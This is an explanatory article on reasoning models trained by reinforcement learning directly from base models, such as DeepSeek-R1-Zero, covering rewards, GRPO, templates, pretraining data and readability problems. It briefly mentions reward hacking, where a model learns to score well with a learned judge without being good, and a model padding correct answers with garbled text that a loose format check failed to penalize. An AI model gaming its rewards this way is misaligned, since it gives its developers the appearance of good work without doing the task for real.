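# Assistant behavior in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models

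## How a model is trained from a base model by reward alone

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually train one in several rounds, some of which have little to do with reasoning and instead teach the model to write readable replies, keep to the user's language, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without those rounds. DeepSeek's engineers took a base model, trained only to predict text, and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They gave it no examples of good replies and no safety training, so any assistant-like behavior it shows must have another source.

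### Base models and the usual route to an assistant

Every chat assistant starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a second question, as in an exam paper. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that base models early in training also often fail to stop and run on into irrelevant text.

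Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts, pair each with a response worth imitating, and train the model to reproduce those responses. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own responses and is trained to favor those that score higher. For chat, the score is normally a preference reward, which comes from another model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Both stages include safety training, with example refusals in the SFT data and low scores for harmful output during reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers of strong open models still use imitation before reinforcement, often repeating the sequence.

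Olmo 3 gives an unusually clear view of what the imitation stage teaches, because the Allen Institute for AI published all of the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Some 1.6 million of these are mathematics, science and code. The rest mostly concern conduct: about 449,000 examples of chat and of following precise instructions, about 99,000 for coverage of other languages, about 90,000 on safety, and 290 prompts about the model's own identity. The team removed examples with heavy repetition, with too many Chinese characters in the reasoning, or with mentions of other AI developers. They next used direct preference optimization, which tunes the model on pairs of better and worse responses, mainly to improve reasoning rather than conduct. After that, they used reinforcement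 learning, largely with rewards that a program can check.

This kind of behavior depends quite directly on the training data. To measure what each type of data contributed, the Olmo team added up to 100,000 examples of one type at a time to a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. With the base mix alone, the model scored 35.7 on IFEval, a test of whether a reply obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised that score to 70.4 and barely changed the score on the MATH benchmark (74.6 before, 74.5 after).

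So a model can be good at mathematics and bad at doing as it is told, and it makes sense to split assistant norms, the conduct people expect from a chat assistant, into behaviors that a model can pass or fail separately. There are five:

- Readability. A person can follow the answer, and the chain of thought if it is on display. Human or AI judges compare responses side by side.
- Language. The model replies in the user's language and does not switch midway. A program can count the share of words in the right language.
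- Instruction following. The reply has the length, format and content that the user asked for. IFEval covers the part that a program can check.
- Refusal. The model declines to help with serious harm. Testers send harmful requests and count the unsafe replies.
- Character. The model gives a steady account of what it is and keeps a steady manner. Testers ask it about itself in different ways and look for contradictions.

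### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

Zero RL is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that human-written solutions can hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that led them to the answer. A model that imitates these solutions gets no practice at those steps. DeepSeek skipped SFT to let the model search more freely for better ways of reasoning, not to change its conduct, but this also removed the training in conduct that SFT provides.

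A base model works by continuing text, so the recipe begins by putting each question inside a template of fixed text. DeepSeek's template opens with the words "A conversation between User and Assistant." It then describes the user asking a question and the Assistant solving it, first thinking through the reasoning and then giving the answer. Two pairs of tags follow, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The template ends with a label for the user, the question, and a label for the Assistant, after which the model starts to write.

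Guo and colleagues deliberately left hints about content out of the template so that they could watch how the model developed without them. The template contains nothing about tone, which language to use, or harmful requests. But it does cast the model as an Assistant, and the pretraining text already contained answers written by other companies' assistants.

At each training step, the model gets 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. A program then scores all 512 answers. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known result and 0 otherwise. For code, it comes from running the submitted program on test cases. A format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, checks that the reasoning is inside its tags.

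Both rewards are verifiable, meaning a program can compute them by checking the answer. DeepSeek did not use learned judges in this training because, over a long run, a model tends to find responses that score well with the judge without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Relying on verifiable rewards narrows the range of questions that can be used. DeepSeek left out even mathematical proofs, since a program cannot easily mark them.

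To turn scores into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. Write r₁ to r₁₆ for the rewards of the 16 answers. The advantage of answer i is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. If an answer beats the average of its group, its advantage is positive and the update makes it more probable. If it falls below the average, the update makes it less probable. The advantage belongs to the answer as a whole, so the wasted sentences in a correct solution get the same credit as the useful ones. (An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, trains an extra network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead and saves the memory.)

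GRPO also limits how much any single update can change the model, and it slightly penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so over a long run the penalty does little to keep the model close to the base model or preserve any good habits the base model had.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers, and took roughly 198 hours on 512 GPUs. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model how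 to check its work.

DeepSeek-V3, which the company trained from the same base in the usual way, scores 39.2% on the same contest, lower than R1-Zero. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares replies to open-ended requests, V3 scores 70.0 and R1-Zero 24.7. The models differ in more than SFT, so these scores can't isolate the cause. Still, they suggest that mathematical skill doesn't by itself make a model good at open-ended requests.

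### A worked example

For example, suppose that all 16 answers to a mathematics question use the tags correctly and 4 of them reach the right result. The format reward adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting the mean cancels it and only the accuracy reward affects the advantages. The mean accuracy reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.

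Two of the four correct answers both get +1.73, although one sets out its steps in plain English, one per line, and the other has no paragraphs and switches into Chinese halfway through and back again. A wrong answer gets −0.58, whether it is courteous and well laid out or written in gibberish. Refusal and character do not come up, because competition problems contain no requests for help with a crime and no questions about who the model is.

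The push is stronger when correct answers are rare. If only 1 answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so that answer's style, whatever it is, gets more than twice the boost. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect.

This training also affects how a model behaves, because any habit that tends to accompany correct answers will spread. Orderly steps may help a model keep track of a long calculation, and a model that ignores part of the question will usually get it wrong, so training could indirectly encourage some clarity and instruction following. But the reward cannot favor the clearer of two equally correct answers. The only norm with its own reward is the use of tags, which is a very narrow form of instruction following. If the format reward is also either 1 or 0, a wrong answer inside the tags receives the same reward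 as a right answer outside them.

### Later zero-RL models

R1-Zero was trained from a single base model, so some of its behaviors could be specific to that base. Four later projects provide a wider range of cases.

- Open-Reasoner-Zero comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, who trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems. They used PPO, a near copy of DeepSeek's template and a reward for correctness alone. Even without a format reward, the models quickly learned to use the tags.
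- SimpleRL-Zoo is the set of ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained from Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek bases, with GRPO and about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. They too rewarded only correctness, having found that strict format rules hurt the weaker models by discouraging exploration.
- Olmo 3 RL-Zero is a group of 7-billion-parameter models from Ettinger and colleagues, with separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat, and one run that mixes them. The instruction-following run rewards an assistant norm directly, which makes it a useful contrast. The base model's training data is public, so researchers can look up what was in it.
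- Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, takes the method to a trillion parameters. The team kept DeepSeek's 16 answers per question and its accuracy and format rewards, and the model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after a first stage of reinforcement learning.

Only the first-stage version of the Ring model is a zero-RL model in the strict sense. After that stage, Tang and colleagues collected the model's shortest correct answers, had the model identify and remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result before doing more reinforcement learning. The finished model has therefore been through a round of SFT on examples chosen for brevity, although the process used no human-written solutions.

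DeepSeek-R1 is not a zero-RL model, although it shares a base with R1-Zero. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two by R1's supervised fine-tuning, which DeepSeek added to fix R1-Zero's readability and language problems. R1 also had preference and safety rewards. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. The largest, at 70 billion parameters, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned for chat, rather than from a base model.

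The distinction matters most for safety, where much of the published testing covers R1 and its distilled versions. DeepSeek's safety report covers R1 and V3 but not R1-Zero. The "DS-R1" models that score 63.6 and 54.0 on safety in Ettinger and colleagues' comparisons are distilled Qwen models. When one of these fails to refuse a harmful request, the cause may be the examples it was trained to imitate or the model it started from, and neither is evidence of what training by reward alone would have done.

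## What the base model already knows about being an assistant

Zero RL trains a model only on answers it writes itself, so a behavior that appears in none of the 16 answers to a question isn't reinforced on that question. *DeepSeek-R1* explains R1-Zero's success partly by saying that pretraining had left V3-Base able to write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. If a zero-RL model acts like an assistant, the base model is the first place to look for the cause.

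How often the base model shows a behavior affects how easily training can reinforce it. If a behavior appears in 1 answer out of 100, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one example about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and the behavior can spread if those answers tend to be correct. At a rate of one in a million, it would appear only about five times in the 5.3 million answers of R1-Zero's whole run, leaving very few examples to reinforce.

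A habit that is very rare in the base model can become much more common during training, but it usually doesn't. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked one habit, writing "wait" before rechecking a step, through 18 zero-RL runs whose base models hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. In the other run, the base model had written it once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it more than a hundred times as often.

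Reinforcement learning can improve skill more than this suggests. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to unfinished base models raised their pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem is correct. Training therefore enabled the models to solve some problems that they had nearly always failed before. Still, the models that did best after training were generally those that had started with higher scores. The starting point should matter even more for conduct, because R1-Zero's rewards don't depend on it, whereas correct answers to these problems were rewarded.

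### Which base models answer a bare question

In March 2025 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested that starting point directly. They took 500 questions from the training set of the MATH benchmark and gave them to six base models: Qwen2.5-7B, two mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and R1-Zero's own base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They compared three ways of presenting a question:

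- No template. The model gets the question and nothing else.
- The R1 template. This is the User and Assistant text from R1-Zero's training.
- The Qwen-Math template. It uses the markup of Qwen's chat models and asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was instructed to score each response 1 if it was an attempt to answer the question, however bad, and 0 if it was irrelevant or rambling. The answering rate is the share of responses that scored 1.

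Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often of the six models, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The R1 template made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often, whereas the Qwen models did best without a template. The team then sampled eight answers to each question from each model, using the template that suited it best. Every model got some questions right, so reinforcement learning could reward correct answers from all six.

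The 100% answering rate covers only mathematical questions, and the judge did not assess clarity, tone or correctness. A model trained on many solved exercises could pass this test and still continue the text of a request for help with an email instead of answering it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a small Mistral base model doing this with an instruction.

Liu and colleagues also measured the average accuracy, in percent, of the two Qwen mathematics models on five mathematics benchmarks under each form of prompt.

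| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Base models are traditionally prompted with four worked examples, but prompting with the question alone produced scores at least 60% higher. The R1 template lowered scores instead. On MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, the larger model's score fell from 69.0% with the question alone to zero with the template.

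An introductory paragraph in the template can't have removed the model's mathematical ability. But a score of zero doesn't show whether the model stopped solving the problems or wrote its answers in a format the marking program couldn't read. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* describes Qwen3 models that scored 20 to more than 40 points below their published MATH-500 results when the program looked for the word "Answer:" and the models apparently put their answers in a box. The zero is therefore good evidence that the template doesn't suit the model, but weaker evidence about what the model wrote.

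### How assistant-like text gets into pretraining

The pretraining data of Qwen2.5-Math included question-answer pairs like those developers use to train chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model saw each question and its answer as one continuous text, which would explain why it answers so readily. If so, it has learned that an answer comes straight after a question, and extra words around the question only make the text less familiar. Liu and colleagues describe such a base model as already "SFT-like". Outsiders can't check this hypothesis without the data.

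They did show that text of this kind can prepare a model for zero RL. They applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a model that is weak at mathematics. The original went from an average of 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with further pretraining on mathematical web text went from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third version, trained on that web text and then on two passes through joined question-answer pairs, went from 0.14% to 20.7%. The third version had also seen more mathematics than the others, so the layout of the text can't explain all of its improvement.

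Qwen's data may also have contained some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama could not do this. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the same Qwen model gained 15.8 points on MATH-500 when researchers rewarded it at random, compared with 24.6 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about what a good answer is, so the improvement must draw on something already in the model, and memorized test questions may help to explain it. Other popular open models, including Llama and OLMo 2 versions, did not respond this way.

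Olmo 3's public data removes the need to guess. After the main pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary documents, its developers ran a shorter stage called mid-training on 100 billion selected tokens. The published list of sources includes these:

- Instruction data makes up about 6% of the mix. Most of it comes from Flan, an older collection of tasks in instruction form. The rest, about 1.45 million documents, comes from the SFT data for Tülu 3, an earlier chat-tuning project.
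- Reasoning traces written by other AI models make up about 8%.
- Synthetic questions and answers make up about 14%.

Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning traces in the mid-training mix to prepare the base model for later training. In a comparison on an intermediate version of the mix, adding them raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, even before that training began. The next stage, which teaches the model to handle long documents, drew about two thirds of its tokens from the same mix. Olmo 3 RL-Zero therefore starts from a base model already trained on more than a million fine-tuning examples, even though it skips supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage.

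The team did remove the chat markup, and separated messages with blank lines instead. In a trial with the special markers that open and close a turn, the model kept writing those markers in its own answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring failed to read the answers, as in the Qwen3 case. The base model has therefore learned what a helpful exchange contains without having seen the usual markup around it.

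DeepSeek says that it used no synthetic text to pretrain V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, however, that some of the web pages in the training data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining. V3 came out in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT. By then people had posted a great deal of chatbot output online, and any large web crawl would collect some of it.

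DeepSeek doesn't say how many of these pages there were, so their influence is hard to judge. The low answering rate fits the company's account fairly well, because chatbot answers scattered among trillions of other tokens would teach a model what an assistant's reply looks like without making it answer questions by default.

Some developers go much further than Olmo's and train assistant behavior into the model from the start of pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) compares three 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining data. One was trained on a fully synthetic corpus that includes instructions and answer formats, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce a valid multiple-choice answer without a second round of training, and even after it they trailed the synthetic-data model by 11 to 17 points. *Synthetic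 Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds first-person reflections on values, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. A model pretrained on such data has had no chat tuning when pretraining ends, but calling what it has learned free of instruction would still be misleading.

### What the word "Assistant" does

A base model that doesn't answer a bare question may still be able to answer it as an assistant would. The R1 template makes use of this by ending where the Assistant's turn begins. In transcripts like this, the next words are usually a cooperative reply on the topic, so a model trained to predict the next words tends to continue the transcript with one.

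V3-Base answered more often under the R1 template, which supports this explanation, but the template contains a description and a pair of tags as well as the label, so the study can't isolate the effect of the word "Assistant". Experiments with other words show how strong such associations can be. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let it write the rest. Making Olmo-3-7B begin with a period, two line breaks and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the zero-RL version.

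The word "okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether this is why starting a reply with "Okay" leads the model to reason carefully, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the data and repeated the mid-training. Without the edit, the model might continue a reply that opened with "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edit, the same opening led to careful reasoning, and accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

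They made a similar change to the prompt, which is closer to what a template does. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about as high as with the ordinary instruction. A phrase in a prompt can therefore elicit whatever kind of text it accompanied in training. The effect extends beyond mathematics, since replies that began with "I'm sorry" tended to become refusals, even of harmless requests.

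Wang and colleagues also compared models before and after zero RL. The two versions differed most in their first two tokens, and made similar predictions when given the same opening. In Olmo, training raised the probability of the helpful opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When the base model was given an opening written by the trained model, it matched the trained model's accuracy. These training runs lasted 300 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, so much longer training may well change more. But a good part of what a short run does seems to be to make the model choose more reliably among kinds of text it could already write.

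*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to their usual Assistant persona. When the researchers pushed the activity of the matching base models in that direction and had them complete sentences about themselves, the models tended to describe helpful kinds of people. The researchers conclude that chat tuning mostly builds on helpful and harmless human characters from pretraining and later adds other associations, such as being an AI. They tested only two model families, but the result suggests that a template can elicit a helpful speaker without also giving an accurate account of what the model is.

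### Fitting the template to the base model

Because base models behave differently, a template that improves one model's answers can worsen another's. The choice of template therefore affects how much improvement appears to come from zero RL. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of their three templates, and given a suitable set of questions, all the versions ended at about 40% average accuracy. That is about 32 points above the model's starting accuracy with the R1 template (7.9%), but only about 7 points above its best starting accuracy (33.1%, with no template). Most of the 32-point gain was accuracy the model had lost by using the R1 template.

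Open-Reasoner-Zero uses nearly the same template, so its results need similarly careful interpretation. Kou and colleagues measured a rise on MATH-500 from 10.8% to 91.4% for its 32-billion-parameter model, but they note that the base model scores poorly under this template in particular.

A model trained with an ill-fitting template also needs more varied questions to recover. Liu and colleagues found that with the R1 template, which fit the model poorly, a narrow set of questions left it at a lower level of performance. With the Qwen-Math template, they got the best final result from a set of simple grade-school problems, presumably because training had to do little more than reinforce what the model could already do.

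Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reached a similar conclusion while training Qwen2.5-32B by zero RL. The common prompt for this method asks for the result after the word "Answer:", but the base model usually puts it in a box. The team found that this mismatch caused what it calls "syntactic friction" and that a prompt closer to the earlier training format gave steadier reasoning. Qwen's own developer describes the boxed format as native to the base model, and a habit that specific suggests that the model was trained on many solved problems.

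For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked far better than the tagged templates of chat-tuned models. They attribute this to the lack of special formatting in mid-training. They chose a plain prompt for each kind of task and also removed unusual formatting from the tests.

These comparisons measure only mathematical performance, but a poor fit between the template and the base model could also affect conduct. If the template suits the base model, the model starts training with its existing way of setting out an answer, and training may leave much of it unchanged. If the template disrupts that habit, the model has to find a new way of answering under a reward that depends only on the result. No experiment described here tests this directly.

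### How far "no instruction data" is true

Many base models are no longer trained on raw text alone. Arcee's announcement *Trinity Large* says that most models released as "base" were trained on some instruction data. Developers have good reason to add it, since ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* reports that synthetic instruction data in pretraining improved its 36-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks.

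Both companies have also released versions without such data for researchers. Arcee's Trinity-Large-TrueBase is a 400-billion-parameter model saved after 10 trillion tokens of training, before Arcee added any instruction data. ByteDance published its model both with and without the synthetic instructions. Neither company promises that these versions were trained without any chatbot text. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in Arcee's full data set are synthetic, mostly made by rephrasing other text, and any recent model's training data can include assistant answers from web pages.

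The claim that a zero-RL model has had no instruction data therefore depends on the base.

| Base model | What its pretraining contained | Is "no instruction data" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Question-answer pairs from chat-model data | No |
| Qwen2.5, general version | Unpublished, but the model answers every bare question | Probably not |
| Olmo 3 | Instruction data, reasoning traces and synthetic questions and answers | No |
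| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | No clear sign of instruction data in these tests | Possibly |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | No synthetic data by design, but chatbot answers on some web pages | Only for data added on purpose |
| TrueBase, and Seed-OSS without synthetic instructions | Instruction data left out on purpose | Yes, apart from what the web contains |

This makes R1-Zero better evidence than Open-Reasoner-Zero or Olmo 3 RL-Zero on whether assistant norms can appear without instruction data. If a model trained from Qwen2.5 replies helpfully, it may have learned to do so in pretraining. R1-Zero's base model had much less of this tendency, although the template gave it a role and web text included examples of how to fill it. Applying the same zero-RL training to the two ByteDance models would be a cleaner test of how much the resulting behavior depends on instruction data in pretraining.

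## Why the output becomes hard to read

DeepSeek criticized R1-Zero's writing when it released the model. Its phrase "poor readability" could cover several faults, and these have different causes:

- Unclear reasoning. The chain of thought may reach the right answer, but a person can't follow how.
- Runaway text. The model repeats itself, or keeps writing after it has finished.
- Bare answers. The final answer gives a result and explains nothing.

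The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability and language mixing as separate problems with R1-Zero's output. The official *DeepSeek-R1* model card adds "endless repetition". Bare answers come up only in the supplement, where DeepSeek explains how it turned R1-Zero's solutions into training examples for R1. R1-Zero's closing summary "only provided the final answer", so the team had another model write out a proper solution. DeepSeek doesn't say how common any of these faults were.

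Answers given without explanation are the easiest readability problem to account for. On a mathematics problem, the reward depends only on the final result, so an explanation inside the answer tags adds no reward. Users who can see the chain of thought can read the working there, but those who see only the answer may get a single number.

### No reward for clear writing

DeepSeek rewarded the use of tags partly because they make the reasoning easier to find and analyze, but the text between the tags can be in any order and style.

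Training can therefore leave a bad habit in place, or spread one that happens to appear in correct answers. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reconsiders its work more often than its base model does, but that doing so isn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

The wording of a reasoning model can drift far from ordinary English. OpenAI's o3, for example, has written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought. A commenter discussing *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* doubts that this is an efficient private shorthand, since a shorthand would be unlikely to repeat the same word. The commenter thinks o3's style changed gradually because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. This is plausible, but o3 is not known to be a zero-RL model, so its output is only indirect evidence about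 such models.

The reasoning that DeepSeek published from R1-Zero is much less strange. In one excerpt, an intermediate version of the model squares both sides of an equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back over its steps. Anyone who knows some algebra can follow the excerpt, though DeepSeek picked it because it was striking, so it may not be typical. Tang and colleagues complain mainly that existing reasoning traces lack clear structure and logical formatting, so "poor readability" may often mean that the text rambles rather than that it is gibberish.

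### Text that never stops

A language model ends its reply by producing a special end-of-text token. If it doesn't, it keeps writing until it hits a length limit, which for R1-Zero was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after step 8,200. Zeng and colleagues found that base models often miss the right place to stop, so zero RL also has to teach them when to stop.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the format reward could do it, using the 104-billion-parameter version of their Ring model. They compared two rules:

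- The loose rule required tags around the reasoning and let anything follow.
- The strict rule also required tags around the answer, and the end-of-text token had to come after the final tag.

Under the loose rule, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The team read the raw text and found that the model was giving its answer and then adding endless garbled text. The strict rule gave credit only to responses that ended properly, which stopped the garbled endings. The team used it for all later training.

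The garbled text could persist under the loose rule because it did not lower the model's reward. When the answer was right, training reinforced the whole output, including the garbled text after the answer, just as it would reinforce a wasted sentence in the middle of a solution. A person reading the output would have spotted the fault at once, but the program checked only for tags and a result.

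This may help explain R1-Zero's endless repetition. DeepSeek describes its format reward as a check on tags and mentions no rule about how a response must end. But the Ring test used a different model, and how a model is run also matters. In its model card, DeepSeek advises setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. The advice covers the whole R1 series, including models that had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so skipping SFT can't be the only cause of endless repetition.

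### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to think longer, and others have often read it the same way. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO.

In the form of GRPO that they analyze, the update divides each answer's contribution by its length. If answer i has advantage Aᵢ and contains Lᵢ tokens, the push on each of its tokens is

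wᵢ = Aᵢ / Lᵢ

Dividing the training signal by response length reinforces each token of a correct answer more strongly when the response is short, which favors brevity. When the answer is wrong, the same division favors longer responses because it reduces the penalty on each token.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that step gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. The table compares both methods on the earlier example in which 4 of 16 answers are right, using 1,000 as the constant and showing the push per token in thousandths.

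| Answer | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +3.46 | +0.75 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +0.35 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.12 | −0.25 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, GRPO penalizes each of its tokens a tenth as much. In Dr. GRPO, an answer's length doesn't affect how strongly each token is rewarded or penalized.

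To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method on questions from the MATH benchmark, using the R1 template and a reward for correctness alone. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter on five test benchmarks. Some growth in length therefore accompanies better reasoning, but growth alone is poor evidence that reasoning has improved.

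The problem also occurs in PPO code. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five public PPO implementations they examined do, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

It is less clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues take their formula from the earlier DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, but the version printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by response length. DeepSeek also notes that PPO usually applies its penalty for drifting from the reference model at every token, so a longer response can build up a larger penalty. GRPO handles the penalty separately, which removes this pressure toward shorter responses.

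Dividing by length clearly affects how long responses get, but not in the same direction in every model. In Tang and colleagues' results for the 104-billion-parameter Ring model, response length stayed flat with the division and grew without it, nearly the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that without the division, a long correct answer carries more total weight than a short one. But a long wrong answer then carries more total weight too, so the net effect should depend on whether longer answers are right more often. That may well have been true for a large model working on hard problems with room for tens of thousands of tokens, and less true for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The two teams also used different training algorithms, so this is only a possible explanation for their conflicting results.

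### Long answers to easy questions

Extra length would bother readers less if it were limited to hard problems. Tang and colleagues tracked the easy questions, those their model already answered correctly on its first attempt, and found that the responses kept getting longer as training went on. They call this effect "length inertia".

They also compared training runs with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only slightly better. The model wrote more about everything, rather than using the extra space only for difficult problems.

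Tang and colleagues say that the model learns to collect more reward by writing more. This can't be quite right for the easiest questions, which don't affect training when all 16 answers are correct. Answers to those questions more likely grew longer because of a general habit the model picked up on harder ones, where longer attempts succeeded more often. Tang and colleagues also call length inertia a flaw of standard reinforcement learning, but they trace it to the rule that adds up tokens without dividing by length, and they report that the other rule kept length flat.

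DeepSeek gives a milder account of R1. It says the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, but still overthinks some simple questions. R1 may have learned when to be brief from supervised fine-tuning, since DeepSeek's examples for that stage included short, tidy solutions to sums such as 5 + 4.

Much of the length seems unnecessary. In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues taught the trillion-parameter model to work at three levels of effort. On AIME 2026, the medium level scored 90.8% and the high level 91.4%. The high level used about 2.6 times as many tokens on average (20,817 against 8,085), so a person checking its output would have far more to read for almost no gain in accuracy.

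### Measurements of illegible reasoning

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure unclear reasoning. Jose gave R1 100 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, without the usual answer choices, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility. R1's mean score was 4.30, and 29.4% of its responses scored 7 or above, many of them complete gibberish.

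The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting the model had set it up badly, and reran Jose's code with a different host. The results, reported in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, were very different. The first column below comes from Jose's raw data, which match the published mean but not the published percentages.

| Measure | Jose's run, hosted by Targon | Rerun, hosted by Novita |
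|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

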